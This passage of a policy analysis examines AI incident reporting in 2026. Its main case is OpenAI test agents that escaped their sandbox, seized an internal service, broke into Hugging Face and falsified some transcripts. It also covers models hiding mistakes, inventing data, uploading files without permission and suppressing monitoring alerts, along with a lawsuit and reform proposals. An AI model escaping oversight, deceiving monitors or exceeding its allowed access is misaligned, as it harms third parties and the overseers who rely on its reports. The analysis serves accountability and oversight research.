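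| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | – | – | – | July | Anthropic |
| Meta systems enter outside organisations' systems | – | – | – | By September | Meta |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | – | – | October | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Early October | October | Anthropic |

Only two of the seven incidents have a complete set of dates. Without the missing detection dates, nobody can test a claim such as "we are not aware of any such event". Reuters' report about the wiki was damaging because it said officials had known.

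### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models can hack, OpenAI switches off some of their safeguards and runs them in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's own network. OpenAI still stated in a heading of its 26 August technical report, published after the attack, that these tests "were conducted in a secure environment". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight.

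The technical report describes six weeks of warnings before the attack:

- **26 May:** By this date, agents in training had reached the internet in a way OpenAI had not intended, partly by sharing information on a message board they had improvised. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this at about the same time.
- **26 June:** Agents in a hacking test took administrator control of the internal service that supplied them with software.
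- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the test, but those on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July:** A second alert led staff to discover the takeover. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' passwords and tightened access.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents found another way to reach the internet.

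From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and passwords that its users had left exposed online. They reached parts of its production systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, three days after the announcement. It told Hugging Face the next day and made its role in the attack public on 21 July.

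If Hugging Face had missed the attack, OpenAI might still have found it on 19 July. But the public would then have depended on OpenAI to disclose it, and OpenAI's silence about the wiki suggests that it might not have. However, a break-in at another company is more serious than the takeover of a dormant wiki, so OpenAI might well have disclosed it.

These events refute any claim that OpenAI's tests were isolated from the internet. The alleged claim of constant oversight is harder to judge. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but staff let the test continue after the first. After the agents escaped again on 8 July, OpenAI took 11 days to detect suspicious activity. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important.

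Outsiders have also not checked the claim in OpenAI's technical report that the safeguards in its commercial products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. OpenAI had switched these safeguards off for the tests, so the attack is not evidence for or against the claim. An investigator with the agents' logs could test the claim by running the recorded activity through the safeguards.

The accounts also differ about why the agents attacked. OpenAI said they were only trying to solve the test. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. If they are right, hiding the answers would not be enough to prevent another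 attack.

### The limits on the outside investigators

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate its agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some joined even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

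The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the agent transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Four subjects were out of scope:

- the earlier incidents during training;
- the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure;
- OpenAI's investigation of the attack;
- its plans to prevent another one.

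Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the report was good but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. His criticism is fair, because an inquiry limited to those 18 days could establish what the agents did but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had more than 100.

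Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about the pressure they felt. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A government investigator with subpoena power would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

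The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, making it look as if the agents had run different commands. This tampering was small in scale, but it shows that an incident report may be wrong even if the developer writes it honestly from its logs. The tamper-resistant logs that federal agencies recommended in October would therefore have to be secure against agents as well as staff.

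Negotiation improved the inquiry. After the investigators complained in a draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues say the company was forthcoming and think the exercise set an excellent precedent.

The strongest evidence about OpenAI's controls nevertheless came from OpenAI itself. In its technical report, the company disclosed that staff had let the test continue on 27 June, which it could have left out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) used that report to show that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. But the outside investigators did not see the technical report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. No independent party has confirmed that OpenAI's list of warnings is complete.

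According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry should establish which safeguards were active and whether agents had deceived people or colluded. It should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

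### What the regulators received

SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" under the law. The Office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

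Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators reported that agents had falsified their transcripts. SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the law arguably covers the falsified transcripts. Snow may still have been right, because the investigators found only small-scale tampering, which may not have shown enough catastrophic risk to count. If even this case is debatable, the law leaves a great deal to the developer's judgement.

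At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot check because the reports are confidential.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He believes the vetoed bill would have covered the attack. That bill, which OpenAI's leaders opposed, would also have required annual third-party audits.

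OpenAI also notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI. The brief notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after such a notice, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. The notice may have helped officials compare OpenAI's account with its public statements, but knowing that OpenAI sent it does not help the public do the same.

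### OpenAI's reporting framework

After the criticism over the wiki, OpenAI said it would develop criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that fell short of a security breach. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models act against their instructions or goals.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The company's safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to publish it. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leaders, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Nobody outside the company takes part in the decision.

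OpenAI's framework calls for disclosing a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. It sets no fixed timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. These cases generally involve third parties, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have been one, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore has no deadline for the incidents most likely to harm other people. OpenAI may publish an initial notice while it investigates, but it can delay details for legal or security reasons.

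OpenAI published six reports with the framework:

- An unreleased model added unrelated instructions to 27 summaries of its own work, including one to ignore messages from its developer.
- While in training, instances of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries that told their later selves to hide mistakes.
- A model used a password-like key that it had found exposed online. When it still could not get the earnings figures it wanted, it invented them.
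- Models uploaded a data file and an image to public websites without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training runs exchanged requests and answers through the internal software service.
- Agents working together put a workbook on a public website so that the others could fetch it, although they had instructions to use only local files.

OpenAI was slow to find some of these cases. Models uploaded the files in October and January, and the company discovered at least one of the uploads on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It discovered the exposed key case the same day. If the framework had existed then, with a 12-day limit running from discovery, that case would have become public by about 10 June, but OpenAI published it on 16 September.

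The company warned that the reports describe individual cases and do not show how often its models misbehave. It also said the reports were not a full account of the cases it knew about and did not reflect the full range or severity of those cases. The warning is correct, and it also means that the small number of reports is not evidence that such behaviour is rare.

OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. This 87% drop would be good evidence of improvement if OpenAI had used the same monitor on similar tasks and the newer model was no better at avoiding detection. To judge this, an outsider would need details of the monitor and the tasks, and the number of summaries behind each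 percentage.

The framework can still help test a safety claim. For example, the report on the workbook refutes any claim that OpenAI's agents always obey instructions to work only with local files. But because OpenAI chooses which cases to report, the absence of a report is not evidence for or against any claim.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 parties that the state may name later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

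The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as writing that OpenAI had developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". He also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

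Evidence could refute some of the statements behind these allegations more easily than others. A judge can compare "constant oversight" with logs that show when monitors were running and what staff did about the alerts. "Strict controls" is vaguer, and OpenAI could argue that its controls were strict but the agents defeated them through previously unknown flaws. That argument is stronger for the first escape than for the one on 8 July, because by then OpenAI knew what its agents could do.

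OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but a loss of control is not necessarily an attack. IBTimes UK stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

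The figure must count events rather than agents, because about 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack alone. If the other events were comparable, it refutes any claim that the attack was a one-off. Testing a claimed failure rate would also require the number of tests, the period they cover and OpenAI's definition of losing control. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents.

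The public learned this number because the attorney general investigated and then sued; it was not available in any register. But the investigation has produced less evidence than a subpoena might suggest. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. The state also relied on OpenAI's voluntary disclosures. In Lecher's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), Bonta likewise complains that the company has not provided detailed information on dozens of other incidents.

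OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem all the major AI developers had found. Its spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general, published detailed technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The other developers' incidents support the first part of the reply, but they do not show whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

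The state brings its two claims under older laws rather than directly under SB 53. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In the second, the state argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests. One advantage of the older laws is that the state does not have to show that a false statement concerned catastrophic risk.

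The fines would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named companies, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count them quite differently. By comparison, a single false statement can bring a fine of up to $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI would probably care more about the other remedies, which include surrendering profits and a court order to change how it tests models. The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and will presumably use the company's own list of warnings in its case.

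The use of that list may lead lawyers at other developers to advise publishing less. OpenAI published a candid account of its mistakes, and less than three months later the state sued it over the same events. But if the state dropped the case because OpenAI had been candid, any developer could excuse a misleading promise by confessing after the damage was done.

### Which reforms would have produced a report

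GovAI makes seven recommendations for improving incident reporting. OpenAI has proposed an amendment to SB 53 that, according to Engadget, would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The table applies these proposals to the incidents of 2026.

| Proposal | Where it would have mattered | A new report to officials? | A public report? |
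|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI 1: report near misses | OpenAI agents' escapes in May and June | Yes | No |
| GovAI 2: cover training, evaluation and internal use | Hugging Face; Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins; probably the visa applications | Yes | No |
| GovAI 3: require independent investigations of serious cases | Hugging Face | Yes, and a fuller one | Only if the law required publication |
| GovAI 4: make agents easier to trace to their developers | Hugging Face; the German wiki | Possibly, from the victim | Possibly, from the victim |
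| GovAI 5: specify which data developers must keep | OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control | No, but better evidence | No |
| GovAI 6: try safe harbours for early, candid reports | The German wiki | Perhaps | No |
| GovAI 7: require plans to fix failures, follow them up and share lessons | OpenAI's return to testing on 7 July | Yes, a plan | Perhaps the lessons |
| OpenAI: monitor for serious incidents | Hugging Face; probably the other break-ins | Only with a matching duty to report | No |

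The first recommendation might have made the most difference. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents on the internet. If the law had treated this as a near miss and given the company 15 days to report it, California would have learned of it about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. An official could then have asked OpenAI what it had done to stop it happening again, and asked other developers the same question.

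This assumes that somebody at OpenAI would have recognised the event as reportable. According to the technical report, even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the significance of the message board. A duty to report any unintended connection to the internet would have been harder to overlook than a vague duty to report near misses, which might have produced no report at all.

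The second recommendation is also needed, because nearly all of these incidents happened while developers were training or testing models. If both recommendations had been in force, officials would probably have received a report on most of the events in the first table. Whether the false police tip would have been reported depends on the definition, since it involved no break-in but did draw a real police department into a test.

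OpenAI's amendment is narrower, covering only conduct that threatens both a third party's security controls and its confidential information. That fits the Hugging Face attack but not the visa applications or the police tip. It would also exclude the June takeover, because the agents took control of OpenAI's own service. OpenAI separately proposed stronger protections against models that get around a developer's internal security, which would address the takeover. But both measures concern what developers do inside the company, and the part of the proposal quoted in Engadget does not require them to report anything.

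Under GovAI's seventh recommendation, a regulator might have tested OpenAI's repairs before the attack. OpenAI tightened access to its software service on 5 and 6 July, resumed the tests on 7 July and lost control of its agents again on 8 July. A regulator reviewing the repairs first might have asked whether OpenAI had looked for other ways the agents could get out. To be useful, the review would have had to take longer than two days, and OpenAI would have had to keep its tests suspended until it ended.

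None of the eight proposals requires the government to publish individual reports. This is deliberate, since GovAI's purpose is to help regulators and developers learn from failures. The fourth proposal, on tracing agents, is the most likely to produce a public report. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July but could not say whose agents were responsible. A victim that can identify the developer can name it publicly without waiting for the developer or a regulator to do so.
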